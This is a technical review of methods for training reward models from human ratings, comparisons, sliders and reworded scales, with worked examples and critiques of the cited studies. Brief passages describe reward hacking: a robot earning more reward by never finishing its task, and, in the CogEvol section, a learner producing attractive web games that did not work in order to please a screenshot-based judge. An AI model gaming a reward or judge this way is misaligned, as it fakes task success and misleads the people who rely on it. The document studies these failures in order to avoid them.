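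*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) suggests designing algorithms that either tolerate every kind of feedback or infer which kind a trainer is giving. To identify the kind, developers could use a recording from the start of training as a fixed reference, and a recording of another task to help rule out fatigue.

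## Algorithms that learn from rating categories

A developer who has collected ratings chooses how the reward model learns from a "4" or a "good" by choosing a loss, the measure of error that training minimizes. Different losses rest on different assumptions about the steps between categories, so two reward models trained on the same ratings can teach a robot different things.

### Three losses

Let r be the reward model's score for a behaviour, and k the rating a person gave it. Regression treats the category as a number and penalises the squared distance from it:

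(r − k)²

Classification treats the categories as separate boxes. The model gives each box a probability, and the loss grows as the probability of the rater's choice, pₖ, shrinks:

−log pₖ

An ordinal model keeps a single score and compares it with thresholds, which it learns together with the scores. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the loss is

−log[Φ(τₖ − r) − Φ(τₖ₋₁ − r)]

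With enough ratings, regression predicts each behaviour's average rating. In the threshold model that average rises with quality, so regression and the ordinal model rank individual behaviours the same way. The two methods can disagree when the learner has to weigh the chance of a better outcome against the chance of a worse one.

Suppose a rater gives a 5 only for exceptional work, with thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 3.5. The robot can deliver a cup carefully or quickly. Its careful deliveries have a quality of 2. Half of its quick deliveries are superb, with a quality of 4.5, and half are clumsy, with a quality of 0.

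| Delivery | 3 or lower | 4 | 5 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 6.7% | 86.6% | 6.7% | 3.99 |
| Quick and superb | 0.0% | 15.9% | 84.1% | 4.84 |
| Quick and clumsy | 69.1% | 30.8% | 0.0% | 2.93 |

Under regression, quick deliveries average 3.89, which is lower than the average for careful ones, so the robot learns to be careful. The ordinal model uses the percentage of deliveries that get each rating to estimate how far apart the deliveries are in quality. A superb delivery gets a 5 in 84.1% of cases, which puts it 1 unit above the threshold for a 5. A careful delivery gets a 5 in 6.7% of cases, which puts it 1.5 units below that threshold, so the two are 2.5 units apart. The same calculation at the threshold for a 4 puts a clumsy delivery 2 units below a careful one. A quick delivery is equally likely to be superb or clumsy, so on average it is 0.25 units better than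 a careful one, and the robot learns to be quick.

Regression gets this wrong because it counts every step between adjacent ratings as 1, although this rater's 4 covers a range of quality three times as wide as the 3. Classification can learn all the percentages in the table, but the robot needs a single reward. If a developer averages the category numbers to get one, the results are again 3.99 and 3.89.

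### Rating-based reinforcement learning step by step

White and colleagues developed a method between classification and an ordinal model. It works as follows:

1. The rater watches a segment, a clip of one or two seconds, and puts it in a category such as "bad", "okay" or "good".
2. The reward model predicts a reward for every step in the segment. The algorithm adds these up, with discounting, to get the segment's predicted return.
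3. The algorithm rescales the predicted returns so that the lowest among the rated segments is 0 and the highest is 1.
4. It sorts the segments by predicted return and places boundaries between the categories, so that each category holds as many segments as the rater put there.
5. It gives each category a probability proportional to exp(−κ(R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁)). Here R is the segment's rescaled return, Bᵢ and Bᵢ₊₁ are the category's lower and upper boundaries, and a higher κ assumes more consistent ratings.
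6. It adjusts the reward model to reduce −log of the probability of the rater's category, summed over all segments.
7. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the predicted rewards. The new policy supplies new segments to rate, and the steps repeat.

Suppose a rater calls two of ten segments bad, three okay and five good. If the rescaled returns are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.45, 0.55, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, the boundaries fall at 0.15 and 0.5. With κ = 30, the loss for a segment with a return of 0.6 is 0.1 if the rater called it good, 2.6 if okay and 9.4 if bad. The loss therefore depends on the order of the categories, because all the probabilities come from one return and one ordered set of boundaries.

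Setting the boundaries by counting adapts the method to generous raters. If the rater calls 80% of segments good, the boundary moves down to match, and the predicted rewards don't have to rise. However, the counts don't help the model distinguish the segments within that 80%. White and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't try to separate segments in the same category and that very uneven categories can harm it.

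The rescaling also doesn't fix the zero point of the reward. If all segments are equally long, adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change the loss. The rewards could therefore be positive at every step. In a task that the robot can end early, it would then get more reward by not finishing, as it does with a generous human trainer.

### The number of categories

White and colleagues first tested the method with simulated ratings, made by dividing the range of the task's true reward into equal parts. They compared it with learning from pairwise comparisons on two simulated walking robots, with ten training runs for each setting. On the two-legged Walker, results improved with more categories, and five or six categories worked better than comparisons. On the four-legged Quadruped, two or three categories worked better than comparisons, but adding more made the results worse.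 They suspect that the equal division was a poor fit for the Quadruped.

One of the researchers then rated segments of behavior from Cheetah, a running robot, on scales with two to eight categories. Scales with three to seven categories did better than those with two or eight. This result agrees with the questionnaire research on scale length, but it comes from one expert and three runs per scale.

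In the user study, 20 people with no experience of the tasks each spent 30 minutes rating segments and 30 minutes comparing pairs, in random order. Seven trained Cheetah, seven trained a swimming robot and six taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip. The rating scale had only two categories, so the study didn't test whether a longer scale is better than comparisons.

Participants gave an average of 14.0 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute. Each comparison shows two clips, so they watched more clips per minute when comparing (17.4). But a two-category rating and a comparison each carry at most one bit, so ratings could supply up to 60% more information in the same time.

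Policies trained on the ratings were about as good as those trained on comparisons, or better. White and colleagues report a clearer advantage for ratings among the three best participants in each task, but this is weak evidence because they chose those participants by their results. The backflip had no score, so the researchers judged videos of the best policies themselves. Participants found comparisons more demanding and discouraging but liked the two methods equally.

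### Tuning the method

Rose, White and colleagues (2025) varied the method's settings in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, again with simulated ratings. They describe the work as unfinished, and many of the results come from three or five runs.

Rose and colleagues made the simulated rater stricter or more generous by raising or lowering its thresholds while training Cheetah. The original method did best with a stricter rater when there were two categories than when there were six. The rater's strictness therefore still matters when the boundaries are set by counting, probably because the thresholds also determine which differences the ratings can show.

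They also tried a new formula for the category probabilities, based on the distance between a segment's return and the middle of each category. It was more stable across levels of strictness, which is a little surprising given the algebra. The original formula equals the new one multiplied by a factor that favors wide categories, exp(κw²/4), where w is the category's width. Without this factor, the most likely category no longer changes at the boundary. If a generous rater calls most segments good and the boundary is at 0.2, the new formula switches from "bad" to "good" only at 0.35. The model will therefore classify as bad some segments that belong among the good ones by the count.

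Ordinary engineering choices mattered at least as much. Replacing one mathematical function in the reward model's neural network raised Cheetah's score with two rating categories from 130 to almost 300. In a separate experiment, the unmodified version scored 584. When settings have effects this large, a modest gap between two algorithms may exist only because one was tuned better.

### Adding regression to classification

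Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, object that a classification loss treats a 3 as no closer to a 4 than to a 1. This is true of plain classification, but much less so of the earlier method, as the losses of 0.1, 2.6 and 9.4 show. Their remedy is to train the reward model on both kinds of loss at once:

L = C/(2λ₁²) + log λ₁ + D/(2λ₂²) + log λ₂

Here C is the classification loss and D is the squared distance between the predicted return and a target. The model learns λ₁ and λ₂ during training. A large λ gives its loss little weight, and the logarithms stop the model from making both weights tiny.

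The target is the natural logarithm of 1 + αS, where S is the category number summed over the steps of the segment. Wu and colleagues set α to 0.5. For a segment of 50 steps and categories numbered from 0 to 4, the targets are 0, 3.26, 3.93, 4.33 and 4.62. The gaps between targets are unequal, but the formula fixes them in advance for every rater. The gap between the lowest two targets is more than ten times as large as the gap between the highest two. For the rater who saved the 5 for exceptional work, these targets would be less accurate than equally spaced ones.

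Wu and colleagues tested the combination on six simulated robots with two to six categories, using 2,000 simulated ratings and ten runs for each setting. It consistently did better than the earlier method and usually beat versions that used only one of the losses or weighted them equally, apart from a few near ties. With a suitable number of categories, it also beat an algorithm trained on the task's true reward.

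That last result is less impressive than it sounds, because the suitable number differed from task to task and the researchers identified it from the results. They also set the thresholds for the simulated ratings by hand for each task. No one has tested whether fixed logarithmic targets suit real people's ratings.

### Learning only the order

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, avoid the question of spacing by training the reward model on ranks. Their method, Ranked Return Regression for RL (R4), picks one behaviour from each category, predicts each behaviour's return and ranks the behaviours by predicted return, from 0 upwards. The loss is the average squared difference between each behaviour's rank and its category number.

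Suppose a bad, an okay and a good delivery, numbered 0, 1 and 2, have predicted returns of 5.1, 3.0 and 9.4. Their ranks are 1, 0 and 2, so the loss is (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.67. Ordinary ranks jump from one whole number to the next, so they provide no useful gradient for training. R4 therefore uses soft ranks, which change smoothly with the returns. It draws 64 such sets of deliveries for each update.

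Kharyal and colleagues prove that this loss is lowest for exactly those reward functions that give every behaviour a higher return than all behaviours from lower categories. The proof rests on three assumptions:

- The rater has a fixed reward function in mind and sorts behaviours by it without error, so that each category covers one range of returns.
- The reward model is able to represent that function.
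- The soft ranks equal the true ranks.

The third condition can be loosened. With five categories, the result still holds if every soft rank is within about 0.39 of the true one. White and colleagues' method lacks this guarantee because its loss pulls returns towards the middle of each category, which can rule out the rater's real reward function.

The guarantee covers only the order of the rewards. If the clumsy, careful and superb deliveries always get a 3, a 4 and a 5, rewards of 0, 1 and 3 give a perfect loss, and so do rewards of 0, 2 and 3. Quick deliveries are better on average than careful ones under the first set of rewards, but worse under the second. The ordinal model could choose between the two sets because the rater was inconsistent, and the percentages showed how far apart the deliveries were. The first assumption is that the rater makes no errors, so the ratings don't contain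 that information.

In Kharyal and colleagues' analysis of noisy ratings, R4 tends to fit each behaviour's average rating, so it still finds the right order if better behaviour gets higher ratings on average. Drift can break this condition, as in the example of ratings pooled from January and June. Kharyal and colleagues also ran a simulated balancing task in which they moved a share of the ratings up or down by one category at random. R4 did about as well with 80% of the ratings changed as the earlier method did with 10%.

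### People who choose their own scale

R4 doesn't need a fixed number of categories, so Kharyal and colleagues let the eight participants in their user study choose how many to use. Participants rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, a one-legged robot hopping forward, or both. They could add a lower category if they later saw a clip worse than their current minimum, and could skip clips they were unsure about. They used between 4 and 12 categories.

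The researchers trained separate reward models for each participant, using 100 of that person's ratings, so a 7 did not have to mean the same thing to everyone. R4's policies did significantly better than those from White and colleagues' method in both tasks. On the hopping task, R4's average final score was 1,410, compared with 724 for the other method. Results with human ratings were only slightly worse than with simulated ones.

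Some participants put just one clip in a category. R4 builds each set by taking one behaviour from every category, so a clip alone in its category appears in all 64 sets of an update. This keeps a generous rater's few low ratings from being outweighed by the high ones, but it also lets one careless low rating have a large effect.

Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with the earlier rating method and three methods that learn from comparisons (PEBBLE, SURF and QPA) on six simulated robot tasks, using simulated ratings and comparisons. R4 had the highest final score in five of the six tasks, and the article reports that its lead over all four alternatives was statistically significant in four tasks. The published averages and standard deviations yield the reported p-values only if each method had about 50 independent results, but each had only five training runs.

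The tests of performance over the whole training period appear to use the five runs. On this measure, R4 was ahead in all 24 comparisons, and 13 of the differences were significant by the article's criterion. It significantly outperformed all four alternatives in one task, not the three reported in the article's text.

The comparison methods also had less information to learn from. In the walking task, the simulated rater started with 16 categories and never made a mistake. A rating on 16 categories can carry up to 4 bits, while a comparison carries at most one, and each method got the same number of ratings or comparisons. The results therefore don't show how R4 would do against comparison methods when the feedback comes from people who are imprecise on long scales.

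After the first 40 ratings, the simulated rater merged some of the lowest categories, because fine distinctions between bad behaviours matter less once the robot improves. Kharyal and colleagues compare this to people adjusting their standards over time. But the algorithm can merge the old ratings in the same way only when the change is explicit, and a person whose idea of "good" has changed may not report it.

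### Scores for whole episodes

Scores can also be turned into comparisons for training a reward model. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) ask the rater to score whole episodes, usually 300 steps long, from 0 to 10. The algorithm pairs up the scored episodes and trains the reward model to prefer the higher-scoring episode in each pair. It can form 79,800 pairs from 400 scores, but these pairs contain only the information in the 400 original judgments.

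People are unlikely to score hundreds of episodes consistently, so the algorithm trusts small gaps less. If two scores differ by d, it trains the model to prefer the higher-scored episode with a probability of

1 − 1/(2(d + 2)²)

This gives a probability of 0.92 for a gap of half a point and 0.99 for five points. The correction is milder than Liu and colleagues suggest. With their settings, the probability never falls below 0.875, although they write that it approaches 0.5 for similar scores.

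In tests on simulated scores with moderate noise added, the correction did better than both uncorrected pairs and a correction that ignored the size of the gap. With twice the noise variance, it still helped a robot arm press a button but did no better than uncorrected pairs in a running task. Each result comes from three runs.

Liu and colleagues also report that their method matched or beat PEBBLE, although they gave PEBBLE more than three times as many pieces of feedback. Each PEBBLE comparison showed two 50-step clips, so three comparisons showed as much behaviour as one 300-step episode. Their method therefore requires fewer judgments, but the rater still has to watch about as much behaviour.

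When scores are unstable, the interface may matter more than the formula. When a person scores an episode, the screen shows four earlier episodes with their scores, two with the most similar predicted returns and two with the most similar movements. If the person's standard has changed, they can revise the old scores to match. In a test with real users, about 300 scores were enough to teach the arm to press the button. The article gives the number of users as two in one place and four in another, and nobody used a version without the earlier episodes on screen.

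### Ordinal reward models for language models

Afsharrad and colleagues apply the ordinal loss to graded comparisons of language-model responses. They compare the difference between the two responses' rewards with the thresholds, which describe how large that difference must be before people call a response "slightly better" or "significantly better". Any generosity a rater shows equally to both responses cancels out in the difference.

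If the model puts every training example in the right category, it can always lower the loss further by scaling up all the rewards and thresholds by the same factor. Under the threshold model, this implies that the raters make almost no errors. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the loss then has no finite best solution, so they add a penalty on large thresholds to keep the values from growing without limit.

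The experiments covered three language models, trained as reward models on two datasets of human judgments and tested on two benchmarks. The best version used symmetric thresholds, so that "A is slightly better" and "B is slightly better" require equally large differences. It had the highest average in seven of the twelve combinations, and methods that set the spacing by hand did best in most of the others. This suggests that learning the spacing helps, but not reliably.

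The thresholds have to be learned together with the reward model from the start. When Afsharrad and colleagues fitted thresholds to a finished reward model, their best result was within one grade of the human judgment for 49% of test examples, compared with 73% for joint training.

They also simulated badly calibrated raters by shifting grades by one level. Even when they shifted every grade, the benchmark results hardly changed, because the thresholds moved to absorb the shift. A harder test would shift only the grades from one month or one rater, so that the shift coincided with other differences between the responses. A single set of thresholds couldn't absorb a shift that affected only some of the grades.

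Models trained only on comparisons can't show whether both responses are bad. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that predicts a probability for each rating on a scale, although it trains mainly on comparisons. Suppose it gives the preferred response an equal chance of a 6 or an 8, and the other response an equal chance of a 5 or a 7. The 8 beats both and the 6 beats only the 5, so the preferred response wins with a probability of 0.75, which training then raises.

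Training on comparisons alone tends to push preferred responses towards the top of the scale and rejected ones towards the bottom, regardless of how good each response is. The researchers therefore add labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" to some responses, which tie each labelled response to one part of the scale. The labels raised the average on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1 point for models of four sizes, but lowered the score on a fourth benchmark. These benchmarks mostly test whether a model picks the better response, so they could easily fail to show an improvement in judging absolute quality.

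### Separate thresholds for each rater

A reward model trained on everyone's ratings together learns the standards of an average rater. *PEBS* (2026) points out that this average may not match any real person. The ordinal model can allow for differences in strictness by giving each rater j an offset bⱼ, which moves all of that person's thresholds:

P(rating ≤ k) = Φ(τₖ + bⱼ − r)

The offset is positive for a strict rater and negative for a generous one. Psychologists have long used similar models, such as the Rasch model of 1960, to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the test.

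To estimate the offsets, developers need to know who gave each rating, but that is not always enough. Suppose Ana rates only clips of kitchen tasks and Ben rates only clips of laundry. If we raise our estimates of Ana's strictness and of every kitchen clip's quality by 1, the predicted ratings stay the same, so no amount of such data can separate her strictness from the quality of the clips. The problem goes away if both rate some of the same clips. With more raters, not every pair needs to share clips, as long as a chain of shared clips connects them all. Assigning clips at random also works, because the raters then see clips of equal quality on average.

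Many annotators rate only a few items, which makes their estimated offsets unreliable. *PEBS* therefore uses shrinkage, which pulls each person's estimates towards the group's, more strongly when the person has given fewer ratings. Suppose, for example, that offsets differ between people with a standard deviation of 0.5 and that the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 1. Someone whose judgments are on average 0.8 units too strict gets an estimated offset of 0.4 after four judgments and 0.77 after 100. *PEBS* also estimates a multiplier for each rater, so it can correct for people who use more or less of the scale.

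For comparisons, developers more commonly adjust for annotators' consistency than for their generosity. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that they often give each annotator a number for how closely their choices follow the underlying reward, which lets the model give more weight to consistent annotators. The review notes that a single number can't describe someone who is reliable on some subjects and careless on others. If annotators want different things, an offset can't resolve the disagreement, so developers also have to decide whose preferences the reward should represent.

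Offsets show only who is more generous than whom. Correcting generosity that all the raters share still takes evidence other than the ratings.

The table shows how each method handles each problem. The column for generous raters covers only their higher ratings overall, because every method loses information when most behaviours get the top rating.

| Method | Unequal steps | Generous rater | Moving thresholds |
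|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on the category number | Assumes equal steps | Rewards rise with the ratings | No |
| White and colleagues | Partly, through uneven boundaries | Boundaries adjust | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Fixes unequal steps in advance | Partly | No |
| Kharyal and colleagues | Uses only the order | Uses only the order | Only changes the rater announces |
| Liu and colleagues | Uses mainly the order | Cancels within pairs | Raters can revise old scores |
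| Afsharrad and colleagues | Learns the steps | Cancels within pairs | No |
| *PEBS* | No | Corrects relative to other raters | No |

Per-rater offsets could also handle moving thresholds if developers treated Ana in January and Ana in June as two raters. She would rate the same frozen reference clips in both months. With 20 clips, the estimate of her shift would have a standard error of about 0.33 units, which is larger than the shift of 0.29 implied by five months of votes on Chatbot Arena. If 25 raters each rated 20 clips twice and developers estimated one shift for the whole group, the standard error would fall to about 0.07.

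## Comparisons, anchors and other ways to collect better feedback

The ratings limit how well an algorithm can correct for generous raters or shifting standards, so developers also try to collect feedback that needs less correction. They can ask people to compare two behaviours, or keep the rating scale and define each level more precisely.

### What cancels in a comparison

In the threshold model, a rater who compares two answers perceives the quality of each with some noise and picks the one that seems better. The chance that she picks the second is

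P(second preferred) = Φ((q₂ − q₁)/(σ√2))

where √2 appears because both perceptions are noisy. The formula contains no thresholds, so it doesn't matter whether the rater is strict or generous, or whether she has grown stricter since January.

Suppose the first answer has quality 0.5, the second has quality 1.5, and σ is 1. One rater's thresholds on a five-star scale are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and a generous rater's thresholds are each 2 units lower.

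| Feedback | Better answer ahead | Tie | Worse answer ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, original thresholds | 61% | 25% | 14% |
| Ratings, thresholds 2 units lower | 16% | 83% | 2% |
| Direct comparison, either rater | 76% | 0% | 24% |

If ties are broken at random, the better answer ranks first 74% of the time with the original thresholds and 57% of the time with the lower ones. Comparisons are therefore only a little more accurate than a five-star scale with well-placed thresholds, but much more accurate than one on which most answers get a 5.

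Comparing two answers cancels a rater's generosity only if it applies equally to both. A rater who enjoys flattery will still favour the flattering answer. Comparisons don't cancel changes in taste either, because different answers will start to win if raters come to care more about accuracy than style. On Chatbot Arena, though, voters' preference for the stronger model held steady through 2024 while they rejected both answers increasingly often.

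### What a comparison leaves out

If the quality of every answer rose by the same amount, the formula would give the same probabilities. Comparisons alone therefore can't show whether any of the answers is good enough to use. They also don't determine the zero point of a robot's reward, so the robot may again get more reward by never finishing its task.

Comparisons also make it hard to weigh one kind of improvement against another. Suppose 60% of a household robot's jobs are in the kitchen and 40% are laundry. People rate its kitchen work 4 and its laundry 1, because it tears clothes. The developers can make the kitchen work neater or stop the tearing, but the robot's small neural network can't learn both.

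| Improvement | Kitchen rating | Laundry rating | Average over all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neater kitchen | 5 | 1 | 3.4 |
| No torn clothes | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

The robot that doesn't tear clothes gets the higher average rating. But if people compare the two versions job by job, the one with the neater kitchen wins 60% of the time. Now suppose the tears are tiny and people rate the torn laundry 3. The version with the neater kitchen then averages 4.2 and is the better choice. Every comparison still comes out the same way, so the comparisons don't show how bad the tears are.

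The ratings can, but the answer still depends on the spacing of the categories. In the first case, stopping the tears is better if the difference in value between a 1 and a 4 is more than 1.5 times the difference between a 4 and a 5.

Developers can partly get round the problem by using raters' mistakes. By the formula, people pick the better of two behaviours 76% of the time when it is one unit better and 98% of the time when it is three units better, so developers can estimate the size of the difference from the size of the majority. This works only if people's judgments of both kinds of difference are equally noisy. If people always notice a crooked row of cups but often miss a tear, the reward model will learn to give the cups more weight. Developers could instead ask people to compare a whole week of each version's work, which would put both differences into one judgment but take far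 longer to watch.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same translations

*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) points out that researchers had promoted comparisons for summarisation and language modelling without evaluating how reliable the signal was.

Two of the researchers from the eBay study had already run such a check with a colleague. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) used 400 pairs of English translations of sentences from German TED talks. The translations in each pair were similar in length but different in quality. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations one at a time on a five-point scale, and 14 others compared the pairs, with "no preference" as an option.

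The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected scale. Each reward model's score is its rank correlation with a measure of how closely a translation matches a human one.

| Measure | Five-point ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| After standardising each rater's scores | 0.28 | Not applicable |
| Most self-consistent raters only | 0.51 | 0.39 |
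| Raters' agreement with their own earlier answers | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Reward model's correlation with quality | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| BLEU after training (27.0 before) | 28.1 | 27.8 |

People who made comparisons agreed with themselves somewhat more, but the difference was not significant. Standardising scores, which means subtracting each rater's average and dividing by the spread of their scores, significantly improved agreement. It removes constant generosity, so developers who know who gave each rating don't need comparisons to do that.

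The 0.51 and 0.39 in the third row are weaker evidence for ratings than they look. Kreutzer and colleagues set a different cut-off for self-consistency in each format, which left eight raters in one group and five in the other. Dropping the less consistent raters also didn't improve the translation system, which scored 28.1 BLEU with or without them.

The ratings produced a better reward model and a significantly better translation system than the comparisons did. Human inconsistency probably wasn't the reason, because the same gap appeared when an automatic quality score replaced the people. In that test, the reward models reached correlations of 0.26 when trained on ratings and 0.13 when trained on comparisons. With so few translations, a score for each one may have given the reward model more information than a judgment on each pair.

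The study's results for ratings were also more encouraging than those from eBay's shoppers. Careful ratings of only 800 translations raised the system's score by 1.1 points when the researchers used them through a reward model, but by only 0.5 when they trained the system directly on the recorded ratings.

### When the two formats disagree

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings and comparisons of answers written by Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Annotators either rated an answer from 1 to 7 or said which of two answers was better, with "equal" as an option. The researchers then checked whether the answer with the higher rating also won the comparison.

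Ratings and comparisons gave different results for 59.4% of the 500 pairs of answers that people judged both ways. Most of these mismatches were mild, with one format producing a tie and the other a preference (45% of all pairs). The two formats favoured opposite answers in only 14.2% of all pairs.

Even so, the agreement was poor. The judgments matched 40.6% of the time, while two unrelated sets with the same shares of ties and wins would have matched 33% of the time. Some of the mismatch is ordinary disagreement between people. When a fourth annotator compared the same answers as three others, they agreed with the majority of the three 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one side chose "equal".

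The coarse scale explains some of the ties. When people rated the answers, 40.8% of the pairs tied, and when they compared them, 30.9% did. About 80% of the answers got more than 4 out of 7, and many got the full 7. But people also seemed to look for different things when rating than when comparing. In one case, annotators who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated them separately marked the dense answer down for not following the instructions.

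Bansal and colleagues tested how this affects a learner by training one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons. The feedback came from the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo because they had too few human judgments to train on. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers from Alpaca, and people judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model.

When people compared the answers directly, Alpaca's unselected answers won 33.9% of the time. Answers picked by a reward model trained on ratings won 39.2%, and those picked by one trained on comparisons won 45.1%. When people rated the answers separately, the two models improved on the unselected answers by about the same amount, 5.0 points for ratings and 4.3 for comparisons. A developer who tests only with comparisons would conclude that comparisons make much better training data, while one who tests with ratings would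 see no real difference.

The comparisons also cost more. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 24,600 ratings cost $150 and its 46,500 comparisons cost $600, partly because the researchers asked for each comparison twice, once with the answers in each order. Nearly half of the comparisons ended in ties, which the training method had to discard.

### A slider between two behaviours

A rater can also say how much better one behaviour is than another. HelpSteer2's graded comparisons do this in coarse steps. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) let people move a slider between two recordings of a robot. The slider runs from no preference in the middle to a strong preference at either end.

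They assume that the slider's position is proportional to the difference in reward until that difference reaches a threshold β, where the person pushes the slider all the way to one end. This threshold differs from person to person, so the robot has to learn it too.

Suppose a robot brings someone a drink, and the person uses a slider to compare two possible deliveries. In the first question, the only difference is that one delivery arrives a minute sooner, and the person moves the slider 0.4 of the way towards it. In the second, one delivery arrives two minutes sooner but spills a little, and the person moves the slider 0.2 of the way towards that one. Saving a minute is then worth 0.4β, and saving two minutes but spilling a little is worth 0.2β, so the spill takes away 0.6β, as much as a delay of a minute and a half. If the person had simply picked the better delivery each time, the answers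 would have shown only that a spill is less bad than a two-minute delay.

Without noise, a slider answer rules out every possibility that a plain choice rules out and usually more, so the worst error it leaves can't be larger. Wilde and colleagues also compared the slider with a choice between "first", "second" and "about equal" in noisy simulations of a driving task with ten features. After 20 questions, the similarity between the learned and true preferences was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with the choice, where 1 is a perfect match.

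They then asked 18 people in one study and 14 in another to teach a real robot to serve a drink, with ten questions for each method. Rewards learned from the slider predicted people's later answers significantly better in both studies. Those later answers were also given with the slider, which may have favoured the slider method. People's answers were also much noisier than those of the simulated users. The researchers set the noise to 0.35 for people, on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.1 in the main simulations.

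Participants liked the behaviour the robot had learned about equally with either method, but found the slider slightly harder to use and no more expressive. The students in the translation study found comparisons a little easier than five-point ratings, but White and colleagues' participants found comparisons more demanding than a two-category rating. Effort seems to depend on how fine a judgment people have to make as well as on whether they compare.

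### Rewording the levels of a scale

*Designing Informative Rating Systems* describes a field experiment on the online labour market where employers' scores had risen for years. For 90 days in the summer of 2018, the market added an optional private question to the form clients complete after a job. It randomly assigned each client to one of six versions of the question or to a control group without it. Garg and Johari analysed data from about 66,000 clients, including the control group.

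Every version had six levels, coded here from 0 to 5. The verbal scales had two negative levels, one neutral and three positive, so that clients could praise most freelancers and still single out the best.

| Scale | Lowest level | Highest level | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 0 | 5 | 4.59 |
| Adjectives | "Terrible" | "Best possible freelancer!" | 3.65 |
| Comparison with others hired | "Worst Freelancer I've Hired" | "Best Freelancer I've Hired" | 3.76 |
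| Expectations | "Much worse than I expected" | "Beyond what I could have expected" | 3.34 |

On the numeric scale, 80.6% of ratings were 5s, while no verbal scale had more than 35.8% of its ratings at the top level. Two freelancers chosen at random would therefore both get the top rating 65% of the time on the numeric scale, but at most 13% of the time on a verbal one. The numeric and adjective scales followed the same question, so the labels must have caused the difference between their ratings.

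The other two versions asked clients to compare the freelancer with others they had hired. One added a note that the answer would not affect the freelancer's score, which made no detectable difference. Fear of harming the freelancer therefore explains little of the remaining generosity, at least on a form that was already private. The second put the levels in random order, and its ratings averaged 3.46 because clients tended to pick whichever level came first.

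Lower ratings aren't necessarily more informative, so Garg and Johari looked at whether clients rehired the same freelancer during the experiment. Clients rehired 1.18 times as often as average after giving the top numeric rating, and 1.56 times as often as average after choosing "Best Freelancer I've Hired". Clients who gave fewer than five points almost never rehired, so the numeric ratings did identify unsatisfactory work but didn't distinguish good work from excellent work.

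As a second check, the researchers estimated each freelancer's quality from ratings by clients who had seen other versions of the question. Verbal ratings separated good freelancers from mediocre ones more clearly than numeric ratings did, although many of the quality estimates were based on only about three ratings. The researchers also modeled how quickly average scores would rank freelancers correctly. In this model, the wording of the levels mattered more than the numbers assigned to them.

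The new ratings did not rise noticeably over the 90 days, whereas the average rose from about 3.8 to 4.1 stars in three months when the same market introduced a numeric scale in 2007. But among clients who gave at least ten ratings in the new experiment, the estimated rise was about a full level per 100 ratings. Few clients hire that often, but a paid annotator may give 100 ratings in a day. If the rise comes from practice, better labels alone won't keep the ratings in a training dataset from drifting upward for long.

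Some of these labels would also suit an AI system badly. "Better than I expected" measures performance against the rater's expectations, so a steadily improving learner's ratings would fall back as people got used to it. "Best I've hired" also changes meaning whenever the rater hires someone better. A developer who wants a fixed standard needs labels that describe the behaviour, such as "the cup is in the cupboard, upright and undamaged".

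### Anchored descriptions for a model judge

*CogEvol* (2026) describes a family of models that turn a course outline into slides or interactive web pages. During training, another AI model scores screenshots of the web pages. This judge gave most pages high scores when its instructions didn't describe what an ordinary or a good page looks like. The developers rewrote the instructions with concrete descriptions of the levels, then tested the old and new instructions on 500 pages from each of two models that had not yet had reinforcement learning.

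The table gives the larger model's average scores out of 5 and its lead over the smaller model.

| What the judge scored | Score before | Score after | Lead before | Lead after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 3.84 | 2.92 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Readability | 4.19 | 3.30 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Aesthetics | 4.49 | 3.28 | 0.87 | 1.11 |
| Following instructions | 4.60 | 3.52 | 1.23 | 0.98 |
| Teaching value | 4.24 | 3.49 | 1.43 | 1.31 |
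| Scientific correctness | 4.88 | 3.54 | 0.68 | 1.17 |

The share of the larger model's pages with full marks for scientific correctness fell from 91% to 3%. The lead grew most for readability and correctness, where both models had averaged above 4 with the old instructions, as we would expect if the ceiling had been hiding real differences. The lead changed less on the other criteria, and shrank on three of them.

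The new scores also agreed better with human ratings of 128 pages, with the rank correlation rising from 0.67 to 0.74. Lowering every score by the same amount would have left this correlation unchanged. But the improvement is uncertain, because a correlation of 0.74 from 128 independent pages has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.65 to 0.81, and these pages came from only eight prompts. The developers also used agreement with people to choose between versions of the instructions, which probably slightly inflates the final figure.

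The developers trained the released models with a judge of this kind, but report no training run that changed only the descriptions. Their clearest training experiment changed how games were scored. The judge had scored them from screenshots, so the learner produced attractive games that didn't work. Better descriptions couldn't have fixed this, because the screenshots didn't show whether the controls worked. The developers added an automatic test that operated the controls and gave unresponsive pages zero. The larger model trained with this test scored 57.6 for games, compared with 18.8 for a version trained without it.

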